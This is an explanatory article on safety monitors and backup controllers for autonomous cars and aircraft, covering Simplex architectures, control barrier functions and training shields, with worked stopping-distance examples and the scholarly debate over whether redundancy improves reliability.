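# Safety monitors and backup controllers in autonomous vehicles and aircraft: whether a second controller improves reliability

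## The parts of a monitored controller and the dispute about adding one

The controller of an autonomous car or aircraft turns sensor readings into commands for the brakes, steering or control surfaces. Many designs add a second, much simpler system that checks these commands and can overrule them. Engineers like this arrangement because the main controller is often too complicated to verify, especially when it is a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The second system is small enough to check thoroughly, and if it catches the main controller's mistakes, engineers don't have to prove that the main controller makes none.

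A complex controller paired with a second system is not obviously more reliable than the complex controller alone. The second system has its own sensors, wiring and software, all of which can fail, and it has the authority to brake hard.

### A car approaching a wall

Such systems have several names, including *run time assurance*. One of the simplest examples in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) is a car approaching a wall. The software driving the car is the *primary controller*. The *monitor* compares the car's speed with the distance left and determines whether continuing is still safe. When it is not, the *backup controller* takes over. In this example, it can be simple software that applies the brakes fully. The monitor and backup controller together form the *backstop*.

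Most of the difficulty is in switching to the backup controller early enough. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, so it must start braking while the obstacle is farther away than that. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The backup controller must therefore take over while the car is still in the *safe set*, which contains the states from which that controller can keep the car out of danger.

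The primary controller may be a *learned controller* (the neural network mentioned above), conventional software or a person. On American F-16 fighters, a ground-collision avoidance system monitors the pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The monitor doesn't need information about how the primary controller reaches its commands. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a large part of the appeal, because the safety check gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after every software update. They also caution that a backstop should raise confidence in a system but cannot replace having some confidence in the primary controller.

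A backstop can fail in two ways. If the car hits a wall because the monitor classified the approach as safe, that is a *missed intervention*, which the reliability literature calls a "Type 1 failure". A *false intervention*, or Type 2 failure, occurs when the monitor misidentifies a drifting plastic bag as a wall and brakes hard on an open road, risking a rear-end collision. Setting the monitor to act earlier and on weaker evidence reduces missed interventions but increases false ones, so any formula for the risk of the whole system has to count both.

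Then there is the question of what the two controllers share. A *channel* is one complete path from sensing to command: a camera, the software that interprets its images, and the resulting brake command, for example. Suppose the monitor has its own software but reads the same camera. Low sun blinds the camera, the driving software fails to detect the wall, and the monitor fails to detect it as well. This is a *common-cause failure*, one fault or condition that disables several channels at once. Its opposite is *independence*, where the failure of one channel does not change the probability that the other fails. With independent channels the probabilities multiply:

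P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails)

If the two channels' failures are not independent, the last term must be the probability that the second channel fails *given that the first has failed*, which can be as high as 1. Much of the dispute is about how large this probability is in practice and whether anyone can measure it.

### Stopping and carrying on

In the example of the car and the wall, the backup controller's task is easy because a stationary car in front of a wall is harmless. A system is *fail-safe* if it can retreat to a harmless state when something breaks, and *fail-operational* if it has to keep working after the fault. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight, so the American certification rule, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces, requires that any failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and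 landing" be "extremely improbable". Hobbs and colleagues quantify "extremely improbable" as one in a billion flight hours.

Road vehicles fall somewhere in between. A delivery robot at walking pace can cut its motors, but for a car in the middle lane of a motorway, stopping there may be the worst option. It needs working steering and brakes for long enough to reach the hard shoulder.

A false intervention can do more harm in an aircraft than in a vehicle that can safely stop. If stopping is harmless, a designer can set the monitor to stop the vehicle whenever there is doubt, and false alarms mostly cause annoyance and delay. In an aircraft, the backup controller has to fly, so if it wrongly takes over from a primary controller that was working properly, it creates a new hazard.

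### The case for more parts

The optimistic side of the dispute goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to get reliable answers from a computer made of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. His *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) treats error as an essential part of the process that the design must account for from the start. His basic method was to give several identical machines the same information and accept the majority's answer. If each of three machines is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 2.8% of the time. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in university slides of the same title, say this means that with enough redundancy, the probability of error goes to zero.

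Martin Landau brought the idea of redundancy to public administration in a 1969 article on duplication and overlap. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) cites him for the contrast between the everyday sense of "redundancy", which is waste, and the engineering sense, which is close to safety. Jonathan Bendor, also writing about government, used car brakes as an example in a passage quoted by Farnam Street. If one braking circuit fails with probability 1/10, two independent circuits both fail with probability 1/100, and three all fail with probability 1/1,000.

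Downer, who criticizes these calculations from a sociological perspective, explains why regulators find them hard to give up. Nobody can test a component for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. But if tests show that a part fails with probability 0.0001 over some period, and failures are independent, then two of them in parallel fail together with probability 0.00000001. The engineer can claim a failure probability ten thousand times lower without more testing. Redundancy is therefore used both to make machines reliable and to demonstrate that they are. Downer mostly accepts the first use but doubts the second, because the calculation depends on the failures being independent.

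He opens with a good example, a British Airways Boeing 747 whose four engines shut down one after another on 24 June 1982, at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean. A 747 can fly relatively safely on one engine, so the industry had regarded the loss of all four on one flight as practically impossible. The aircraft was left gliding 80 nautical miles from land and 180 from a usable runway. Volcanic ash had clogged the engines. They restarted after the aircraft sank out of the ash cloud, and the crew landed at Jakarta.

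By the multiplication rule, four engines that each fail on one flight in ten thousand would all fail together once in 10¹⁶ flights. The rule did not apply because the four engines took in the same air and so shared a cause of failure. They also recovered together for the same reason. Because the industry believed the calculation, it taught pilots to treat signs of a quadruple engine failure as an instrument fault.

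### How an added safeguard can cause an accident

The ash cloud shows that redundancy can improve reliability less than the arithmetic predicts. But a 747 with two engines would have been no better off in the cloud, so the example is not evidence that redundancy does harm. To argue that it does, the pessimists must show that the extra part can itself cause an accident.

Downer reports that Charles Perrow, in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, argued that every added component can interact with the others in ways nobody planned, until the system becomes opaque even to its designers. Perrow thought the Space Shuttle's extensive redundancy had done this. In a more direct example, Farnam Street reports that an emergency safety device at the Fermi nuclear reactor broke off and blocked a pipe that carried coolant to the core.

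Downer uses deliberately absurd numbers to argue that two aircraft engines can be safer than four. The example assumes that each engine fails on one flight in ten, independently of the others, that one engine is enough to fly on, and that one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about guards at nuclear plants, uses a similar example but assumes that 40 per cent of failures disable all the other engines. If each engine fails on one flight in ten in both examples, the chances of losing the aircraft on a single flight are as follows.

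| Engines | No failure is destructive | 10% of failures are destructive | 40% of failures are destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.9% | 15.1% |

In the column without destructive failures, which follows von Neumann's assumptions, each added engine lowers the risk. In the other two columns, the best number of engines is two. A second engine lowers the risk only if fewer than half of all failures are destructive, however often engines fail. Real engines are much more reliable than these, but the trade-off is similar enough that Boeing used this kind of analysis, with its own probabilities, to argue for two engines on the 777.

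Reasoning from engines to backstops requires care, because a second engine does the same job as the first, while a backstop does a simpler job and has authority over the primary controller. The backstop failure most like an exploding engine is a false intervention at a bad moment. A designer cannot remove that possibility without removing the authority that makes the backstop useful.

Redundant parts need *redundancy management*, the logic that compares channels, declares one of them faulty and switches to another. Downer points out that this logic has to be as reliable as the most critical thing it manages. Making it redundant too would require another layer of management above it, and so on without end, so eventually some component has to work without a backup. The hope is that this component can be simpler than what it supervises, which seems reasonable for a monitor that compares speed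 with distance. However, Downer observes that management systems tend to become very complex themselves.

### Sagan's three mechanisms

Sagan argued against the plan, popular after the September 2001 attacks, to protect nuclear plants by posting more guards. He made the most systematic statement of the pessimists' case, describing three ways added protection can backfire.

Components designed to be independent may still share a hidden cause of failure, and each added component creates another opportunity for one. The shared cause can be a person. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which several engines failed in one flight because the same maintenance staff had worked on all three and had left the same sealing rings out of each. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans now have to assign different people to the same job on different engines.

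Another is what Sagan called social shirking, where people put in less effort because they expect a backup to cover for them. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, discusses the two American F-15 pilots who shot down friendly Black Hawk helicopters. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently. He could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that social shirking also led to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. This explanation is a guess, since a smaller group of reviewers might have missed the fault too.

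Two computers cannot shirk in this sense because, as Sagan noted, mechanical parts are unaware of each other. But a driver may watch the road less because the car brakes by itself, and a design team may test a component less rigorously because another one backs it up. Downer mentions this temptation in design, and Hobbs and colleagues warn against the same attitude.

The remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people operate more dangerously because the protection is there. One of Sagan's examples, in the extracts that Farnam Street prints, is the childproof aspirin cap, which led to more poisonings because parents began leaving the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. Another is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold would stiffen the rubber O-ring sealing a joint in the booster. Four senior managers at the manufacturer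 dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that there was a second O-ring behind the first, but the cold stiffened both.

Historians disagree about why the Challenger accident happened. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch on schedule, while Diane Vaughan's study attributes the accident to rules and habits that had made known risks look acceptable. Even in Sagan's account, a common cause was responsible for much of the failure. The 1988 crash at the Habsheim air show, in which an Airbus A320 flew into trees at the end of the runway, is also disputed. One commentator cited by Downer blamed the pilot, who he said had come to trust the flight computer to get him out of any situation. The pilot blamed a faulty altimeter. Individual accidents are poor evidence for overcompensation because they require a judgement about what somebody would have done without the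 safeguard. Comparisons across many drivers, such as those of cars with and without anti-lock brakes, have a better chance of detecting it.

Norman adds that safeguards can also fail because conscientious people defeat the ones that stop them from working, by propping open the locked door or writing down the password. A driver might likewise disable a braking system that keeps stopping the car for no reason, and the system would then fail to brake when it was needed.

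### The replies to Sagan

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, granted that Sagan had identified real effects and added a few more (guards on longer shifts get tired, and hurried recruiting lowers standards). He argued that these effects are a reason to work through the numbers, not proof that extra protection is useless or harmful. Sagan's result depends heavily on one assumption. In his model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection at all. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness to 85 per cent of its previous level, and the collapse disappears. If the factor is 95 per cent, the force becomes almost perfectly effective and stays that way well beyond fifteen guards.

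Bunn thought multiplication was more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and nobody with experience of them believes that a sixth guard reduces effectiveness to zero. A larger force also has advantages, since it makes it possible to require that two people always be present at critical tasks, and one traitor among twenty matters much less than one among five. But he acknowledged that no public data existed on the strength of any of these effects, and proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage.

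In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's mechanisms on a computer, switching them on separately. In the conference version of the paper, managers start with eight guards when ten are needed, and hire more as long as security seems to fall short. With no other effects, security rises to the target and stays there.

The next factor is the common cause, which in this setting is infiltration. The number of infiltrators grows with the number of guards, and grows faster once the guards exceed the managers' fixed capacity to supervise them. Security now rises at first but starts to fall before it reaches the target, and it keeps falling as the managers respond by hiring more guards. Shirking worsens the damage from infiltration but does not cause this decline alone. Even when doubling the force cuts each guard's effectiveness to 55 per cent, a system with only shirking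 reaches its target, though it wastes people along the way. Overcompensation, in which managers open new risky facilities whenever security looks good, does not make the system backfire by itself either, but it brings the system to a point where infiltration easily makes it backfire, however weak the adversary was at the start.

Every input to the model is an assumption, so the simulation tests Sagan's reasoning but cannot show how often any of this happens. Ghaffarzadegan notes that shirking remains harmless under other choices of curve as long as effectiveness never drops to zero, which is the assumption that Bunn attacked in Sagan. Adding guards stopped backfiring when the managers expanded their capacity to supervise along with the guard force. The equivalent in a vehicle would be adding a channel along with an adequate way to tell when it is wrong.

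Downer is closer to Bunn than his examples might suggest. He calls redundancy indispensable and accepts that airliners generally turn out about as safe as regulators predict. He credits experience for those predictions, since each new airliner closely resembles older ones with long records. Regulators have to rely much more on the multiplication when a new technology has no such record, which is a concern for a learned controller with a new kind of backstop.

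### Evidence that could settle it

Probability models can show which quantities matter and how much dependence between channels a design can tolerate, as the engine table does on a small scale, but the values of those quantities have to come from elsewhere. Researchers can get some of them from experiments, by running the same primary controller with and without a backstop, or by having separate teams write the same program and counting how often the versions fail on the same input. An experiment covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include, and nobody had thought of volcanic ash before the 747 incident in 1982.

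Accident investigations can reveal failures in conditions that nobody imagined beforehand. They can establish, in more detail than any other source, that a monitor acted on a bad sensor or that two channels issued conflicting commands. They provide almno evidence about frequency, because a flight that the backstop saved usually lands without an inquiry. Accident statistics do measure frequency. They compare vehicles with and without a backstop, or the years before and after its introduction, and they count its successes as well as its failures. But it is hard to attribute a difference to the backstop, because new safety equipment tends to arrive on newer vehicles, with different drivers or better-trained crews. In aviation, accidents are also so rare that a real difference can take decades to show.

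## How a backstop decides to intervene and takes control

A backstop works inside the vehicle's control loop, which repeats many times a second. In each cycle, the primary controller reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as a braking force or steering angle, and the monitor predicts where that command would take the vehicle. If the predicted state is safe, the command goes to the brakes and steering unchanged. Otherwise, the backstop corrects the command or replaces it with one from the backup controller.

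Hobbs and colleagues treat the backstop as a function that takes the vehicle's state and the primary controller's proposed command and returns the command sent to the actuators. The returned command must keep the vehicle safe and, as far as safety permits, stay close to the proposed one. The safety requirement alone would be trivial to meet for most cars, because the backstop could keep the brakes on all the time.

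### Allowed states and the safe set

The designer first has to specify what must never happen. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, two aircraft in formation must never be less than 30 metres apart. Any state that currently meets this requirement is an *allowed state*. A wingman 31 metres from the leader and closing fast is in an allowed state, even if no turn or climb can now prevent the collision. The safe set is smaller and excludes that state because the collision is already unavoidable.

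A monitor that checked only for allowed states would therefore intervene too late. Checking against the safe set works because a vehicle inside the set stays there once the backup controller takes over, a property called *invariance*. The monitor therefore doesn't have to look beyond the next state if it can establish that this state is in the set.

The safe set depends on the backup controller as well as the vehicle. A car's safe set is smaller if its backup controller can only brake than if the controller can also steer around an obstacle. The largest safe set that any controller could achieve is the *viability kernel*. Designers usually use a smaller set because the kernel is hard to compute for a vehicle with many state variables (position, speed, heading, tyre slip and so on). A small safe set causes unnecessary interventions in states from which a better backup controller could still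 have recovered.

Engineers can compute the safe set in advance and store it as a formula, which makes the run-time check very fast. This computation is often intractable for complicated vehicles, so the monitor instead simulates the backup controller from the predicted state onwards. The simulated vehicle has to stay in allowed states and end somewhere it can remain indefinitely. A car might stop in a safe place, and a fixed-wing aircraft might fly a holding circle. Without this condition on the endpoint, a five-second simulation shows only that the next five seconds are safe. Longer simulations can show that more states are safe, but errors in the model and measurements make the prediction less accurate the further ahead it runs.

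### A stopping distance on dry and wet roads

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller brakes in a straight line. Sensing, computing and building up brake pressure take 0.5 seconds in total, during which the car covers 10 metres. It then brakes at 6 m/s². The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so

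stopping distance = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

The car is in the safe set if it has at least 43.3 metres of clear road ahead. On a wet road, the tyres might decelerate the car at only 4 m/s². The car still travels 10 metres during the delay, but it then needs 50 metres to brake, for a total of 60 metres.

The designer has to put some figure for the braking into the monitor, and either of these is wrong on some roads.

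| Monitor assumes | Actual road | Monitor intervenes at | Car needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | 43.3 m | 43.3 m | Stops just in time |
| Dry | Wet | 43.3 m | 60 m | Hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s |
| Wet | Wet | 60 m | 60 m | Stops just in time |
| Wet | Dry | 60 m | 43.3 m | Stops 16.7 m short |

The collision at 11.5 m/s, or about 42 km/h, counts as a missed intervention because the monitor acted too late to prevent it. With the wet-road setting on a dry road, the monitor brakes about 0.8 seconds before it has to. If the primary controller was about to brake at 50 metres, which leaves enough room on a dry road, the backstop overrides it unnecessarily. Estimating grip while driving would help, but the tyres' limit is hard to estimate until they are braking or cornering hard.

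The length of the control cycle matters too. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. At 44 metres on a dry road the car can still stop, but after one more cycle at the same speed it will be at 42 metres, which is too close. The monitor therefore has to test the state that the command would lead to rather than the present one.

### Switching to a verified controller

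The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture*, which switches between two complete controllers. It passes the primary controller's command if the resulting state would be in the safe set, and otherwise applies the backup controller's command. Before the vehicle goes into service, engineers verify the monitor and the backup controller but not the primary controller.

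As long as commands pass the test, each new state is in the safe set. When a command fails, the monitor rejects it before it takes effect, so the vehicle is still in the safe set when the backup controller takes over and keeps it there.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways to test whether a command could take the vehicle outside the safe set within one cycle. If the model of the vehicle is exact, the monitor can simulate one cycle and check the result. If the model allows for uncertainty, the monitor can compute every state the vehicle might reach in one cycle and reject the command if any of them lies outside the safe set. The crudest method is to shrink the safe set by the most the state could change in one cycle and reject every command once the vehicle is outside the smaller set. This method takes almost no computation but intervenes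 earliest.

A practical weakness of Simplex is that someone must prove the backup controller works. When the vehicle's equations and limits are linear, a standard calculation produces both a backup controller and a switching rule, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or computer-controlled machines). They say they know of no direct method for nonlinear systems, which include most vehicles of interest.

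The switch is also abrupt. A car that either follows its primary controller or brakes as hard as it can will be unpleasant to ride in, and near the boundary of the safe set it may alternate rapidly between the two. Hobbs and colleagues mention wear on the actuators as another drawback. Designers can soften the transition by blending the two commands as the car nears the boundary, though that makes the backstop a little harder to verify.

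A vehicle that faces several dangers may need several backup manoeuvres, and these can conflict. For example, an aircraft might be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If a separate backstop handles each danger, additional logic has to choose between them. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft pulls up and may cross the airspace boundary while doing so. A single backstop that considers both limits could look for a climbing turn that respects both, but it costs much more to build. Separate backstops are easier to verify one at a time, but the logic that chooses between them becomes a critical component itself, which is another instance of Downer's problem of redundancy management.

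### Checking the backup plan at run time

The Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues removes the need to prove the backup controller correct. The monitor checks each plan before the vehicle depends on it, so the backup controller can be a neural network or anything else that produces plans.

In every cycle, the primary controller proposes a command, and the backup controller builds a plan that begins with that command and then brings the vehicle to safety. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, it keeps the old plan. The vehicle then executes the first command of the stored plan, and that command is removed from the plan. When only one command is left, such as "remain stopped", the vehicle repeats it indefinitely.

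For example, when the car on the dry road is 46 metres from the obstacle, the primary controller proposes to hold 20 m/s for another tenth of a second. Holding speed for one cycle and then braking fully needs 2 + 43.3 = 45.3 metres, so the monitor accepts the plan. One cycle later, the car is 44 metres from the obstacle and the primary controller makes the same proposal. The monitor rejects it because it again needs 45.3 metres. The car then carries out the rest of the plan accepted earlier, which is to brake fully, and stops after 43.3 metres with 0.7 metres to spare.

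Mehmood and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe, whatever the two controllers output, if it starts with a safe plan in store and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. If the backup controller produces nonsense, the monitor rejects it. If a controller gets stuck in an infinite loop, or the monitor's own simulation takes too long, the vehicle carries on with the stored plan. A monitor that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, so a second theorem gives conditions under which the primary controller keeps control throughout. Its commands must always leave some safe plan available, the backup controller must find a plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan. Real backup controllers and monitors will fall short of the last two conditions, which will cause false interventions.

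How the plan should end depends on the vehicle. A car can pull over and stop. For a group of fast fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that don't intersect until a person intervenes. Fuel limits how long the aircraft can circle, so the plan can't keep them safe indefinitely, but it gives someone time to arrange a landing.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

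Other designs leave the primary controller in charge and change its command as little as possible. Most use a *control barrier function*, written h(x), which assigns a number to every state x. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It works like a safety margin, and the filter limits how fast it may shrink.

For a vehicle whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f(x) is what the vehicle would do without a command and g(x) is the effect of the command, the filter solves this problem in every cycle:

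choose u to minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

and to u being a command that the actuators can deliver

The first term of the constraint is the rate of change of the margin h. The function α is zero when h is zero and rises with h. Far inside the safe set, α(h) is large, so the constraint allows the margin to shrink quickly. At the boundary, α(h) is zero, so the margin cannot shrink and the vehicle cannot cross it.

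To apply this to the car, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and u the acceleration, which is negative for braking. The strongest braking is 6 m/s², and the delay is left out to keep the algebra short. The margin is the distance minus the braking distance, h = d − v²/12. With α(h) = h, the constraint simplifies to

u ≤ 6 × (h/v − 1)

At 20 m/s and 100 metres from the obstacle, the limit on acceleration is 14 m/s², far beyond what an ordinary car can do, so the filter changes nothing. At the same speed and 53.3 metres, the limit is zero, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 43.3 metres it must brake at 3 m/s² or harder, and at 33.3 metres it must brake at the full 6 m/s². If the primary controller is already braking harder than the limit requires, its command passes unchanged. A larger α would make the filter intervene later and more sharply.

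The simpler choice h = d would not work. The brakes act on speed and not directly on distance, so u would drop out of the constraint and the filter would have nothing to adjust. The barrier function must account for the vehicle's momentum, which is why the safe set differs from the set of allowed states.

The designer also has to show that some available command always satisfies the constraint. In the car example, full braking satisfies it as long as h is not negative. For a complicated vehicle, the main difficulty is finding a function with this property. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the optimisation has no solution.

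One way to avoid this difficulty is to derive the barrier from a simulated backup manoeuvre. But a single manoeuvre may be a poor choice in some places, and the filter will then overrule a primary controller whose course was safe. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) instead simulate a library of manoeuvres, including the primary controller's intended course. The filter records the smallest margin for each manoeuvre over the next few seconds. Among the manoeuvres that stay safe, it selects the one that leaves the widest choice of commands, then solves the optimisation once.

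The example of a hospital robot shows why stopping is not always the right backup. The robot meets stretchers that fill a corridor and move at 3.0 metres per second, slightly faster than its top speed of 2.85. If it stops, it blocks them, and if it reverses, they catch up with it. It has to turn into a side room, and it can plan this only when it sees an open doorway.

Kim and colleagues accept a weaker safety guarantee in exchange for this flexibility. In the corridor, they simulate 7.2 seconds into the future, which guarantees safety beyond that only if the manoeuvre ends in a state that the robot can maintain. If no manoeuvre in the library passes, the filter applies the one with the largest margin, even though it may be unsafe.

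### Shields during training

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and on a real vehicle some of the errors could be dangerous. A *shield* is a backstop that checks each action the controller proposes and substitutes a safe one if the action would take the vehicle out of the safe set. Simplex uses much the same rule, but a shield's substitutions also affect what the controller learns.

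Phan and colleagues compare two ways to train a controller when a backup replaces its unsafe action. In the first, the learning algorithm receives the substitute action as though the controller had chosen it. The algorithm then gets no evidence that the original action was bad, and in tests with an inverted pendulum, controllers trained this way kept proposing unsafe actions. Phan and colleagues prefer the second method, which records the unsafe action with a large penalty, without executing it, while the backup controller brings the trial to a safe end.

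If the shield stays on the vehicle as a backstop after training, a controller that never learned to avoid unsafe actions will make it intervene often. A training record without accidents doesn't show that engineers can safely remove the shield, because the shield may have prevented them all.

### Handing control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the backup controller in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently after it takes over. This makes sense if an intervention means that the primary controller is broken, but less sense if a delivery robot has issued one bad command and must then wait at the kerb for a technician.

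Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* backstops, which return control as soon as the danger condition clears, from *latched* ones, which keep control until a separate release condition is met. An unlatched backstop on the car could produce an unpleasant cycle in which the backup controller brakes until the car is just inside the safe set, the primary controller accelerates again, and the backup controller brakes again. A latched backstop might hold control for a fixed time, until a person resets it, or until the vehicle reaches a certain state. The F-16's system, for example, waits until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

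Phan and colleagues designed the Neural Simplex architecture largely around returning control to the learned controller, and they propose two conditions for doing so. The monitor can simulate the learned controller for some number of cycles and return control only if none of its commands would trigger another intervention, or it can wait until the vehicle is a set distance inside the boundary. Both conditions are stricter than the absence of danger, which prevents rapid switching between controllers. The choice of condition does not affect the safety proof, because the monitor keeps testing every command after the learned controller resumes. But it changes how many commands the monitor has to check, and an imperfect monitor could miss something each time.

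Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller while the backup controller is driving. The learned controller continues to propose actions, which the vehicle does not execute. The system simulates what each action would have done, penalises the unsafe ones and adjusts the network so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake when it regains control. Retraining can reduce interventions, but engineers have not tested the retrained network. Their earlier tests give less confidence in it, so the safety argument depends more on the backstop.

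Black-Box Simplex needs no separate release condition, because the primary controller regains control in the first cycle where its proposal leads to an acceptable plan. A barrier-function filter never has to return control, because it always starts from the primary controller's command.

### What the guarantee assumes

All of these safety proofs assume that the model of the vehicle's motion is correct, the monitor has the right state, the computation finishes in time, and every command passes through the backstop.

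The wet-road failure comes from an error in the model. Designers can allow for such errors by specifying a range of disturbances and requiring the command to be safe for every value in it. If the range covers braking between 4 and 6 m/s², the monitor has to use 4 and intervene at 60 metres, which is safe in the wet but causes false interventions in the dry. The guarantee doesn't cover conditions outside the range. On ice that allows only 1.5 m/s², the car would need about 143 metres.

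An error in the measured state can do just as much damage. If a faulty sensor reports 18 m/s when the car is doing 20, the monitor computes a stopping distance of 9 + 27 = 36 metres. It intervenes 7.3 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The proofs generally assume the state is accurate. Phan and colleagues assume both controllers have access to the full state, and Kim and colleagues assume the map of free space around the robot is already conservative enough to cover sensing errors. These assumptions are reasonable for a paper on control, but they leave out much of the problem for a car that finds obstacles with a neural network.

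The problem is worse if the primary controller and the monitor depend on the same network. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, warns that a system that uses shared representations to act and to evaluate its actions is open to common-cause failure. In its hypothetical example, a robot's internal model loses track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path. The planner selects that path, and the robot may react too late to stop. A monitor that used the same internal model would also approve the path, however rigorous the monitor's proof.

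Some backstops have additional monitors that check whether each sensor is still sending data and whether its values are plausible. The designer has to decide what the backstop should do when a check fails. If it acts on bad data, it may steer a vehicle that is working properly into danger, but if it switches itself off, it leaves the vehicle without the backstop's protection. A simple range check would also miss a speed reading stuck at 18 m/s, because that value is within the plausible range.

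Kim and colleagues report mean computing times of milliseconds, but a guarantee needs an upper limit on the slowest cycle, or a safe action to take when a cycle runs past its time limit. The stored plan in Black-Box Simplex provides that action. Without it, the car travels another 2 metres before responding for every extra tenth of a second of computing.

A second computer with access to the brakes could bypass the backstop. So could a failure in an operating system that both controllers share, since a crash in one controller would stop the other. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware for this reason. An off switch also lets people bypass the backstop, though they may insist on having one.

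### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The checks so far concern the vehicle's state, but another kind of monitor judges whether a learned controller's situation resembles its training data. A network that has never processed an image of snow still issues steering commands in heavy snow, and those commands can look normal. Engineers call inputs that don't resemble the training data *out-of-distribution*.

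One common way to detect unfamiliar inputs is with an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then reconstructs it from that code. Engineers train the autoencoder on the same data as the learned controller, so it reconstructs similar inputs well and tends to reconstruct others badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

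Engineers have to set a threshold to turn this score into a decision, and the evidence for any threshold is statistical. If 1 in 100 ordinary images exceeds the threshold, a camera taking ten images a second will cause about six false alarms a minute. Engineers can measure this rate from a fresh sample of ordinary driving, but they can't measure how many dangerous unfamiliar inputs fall below the threshold, because that would require a representative sample of situations that nobody has anticipated. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A car may drive safely past a building it has never encountered and crash on a familiar road because of a fault that the camera doesn't show.

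A monitor that relies on reconstruction error can give a warning but not a Simplex-style guarantee, because the error has no known relationship to whether the car can stop. The stopping-distance calculation covers every speed and distance within its assumptions, including combinations that never occurred in testing.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) combines a barrier-function filter, which supplies the safety guarantee, with an autoencoder's score, which adjusts only how cautious the filter is. The filter controls a small simulated racing car and measures its clearance from the track boundary under the best of three emergency manoeuvres: braking while steering straight, fully left or fully right. This margin may shrink by up to 55 per cent in one cycle when the observations are familiar. The limit falls to 8 per cent when they are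 completely unfamiliar, so the filter intervenes earlier and more gently.

Every setting in this range is safe as long as the filter's model is correct, so a wrong score cannot break the guarantee. If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, but the extra caution may still help if the learned controller is in unfamiliar territory where the model fails. In the simulations, Borquez and Fisac reduced the tyre grip without updating the filter's model. The autoencoder could not detect the loss of grip either, but it did respond to sharp corners, which were missing from the training tracks and happened to be where the loss of grip mattered most. On a gentle, familiar bend covered in ice, the score would have indicated high confidence.

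### Backstops for learned driving

An *end-to-end* driving policy uses learning for the whole process, from sensor data to a planned route or command. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds that most public work supports its safety claims with benchmark results rather than formal guarantees. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need some run-time mechanism to monitor or constrain the learned planner. Recent designs differ considerably in what that mechanism has to do.

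Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extend runtime assurance beyond preventing collisions. A car can drive safely and still skip a required stop, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel before reaching its destination. Their monitor simulates the proposed command several steps ahead and checks the distance to other vehicles, the time to a collision, the distance to the road edge, the remaining stops, restricted areas and fuel. If any check fails, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. The main version uses a rule-based planner with deliberately inserted faults, but they also ran a small pilot with a neural network trained for motorway driving.

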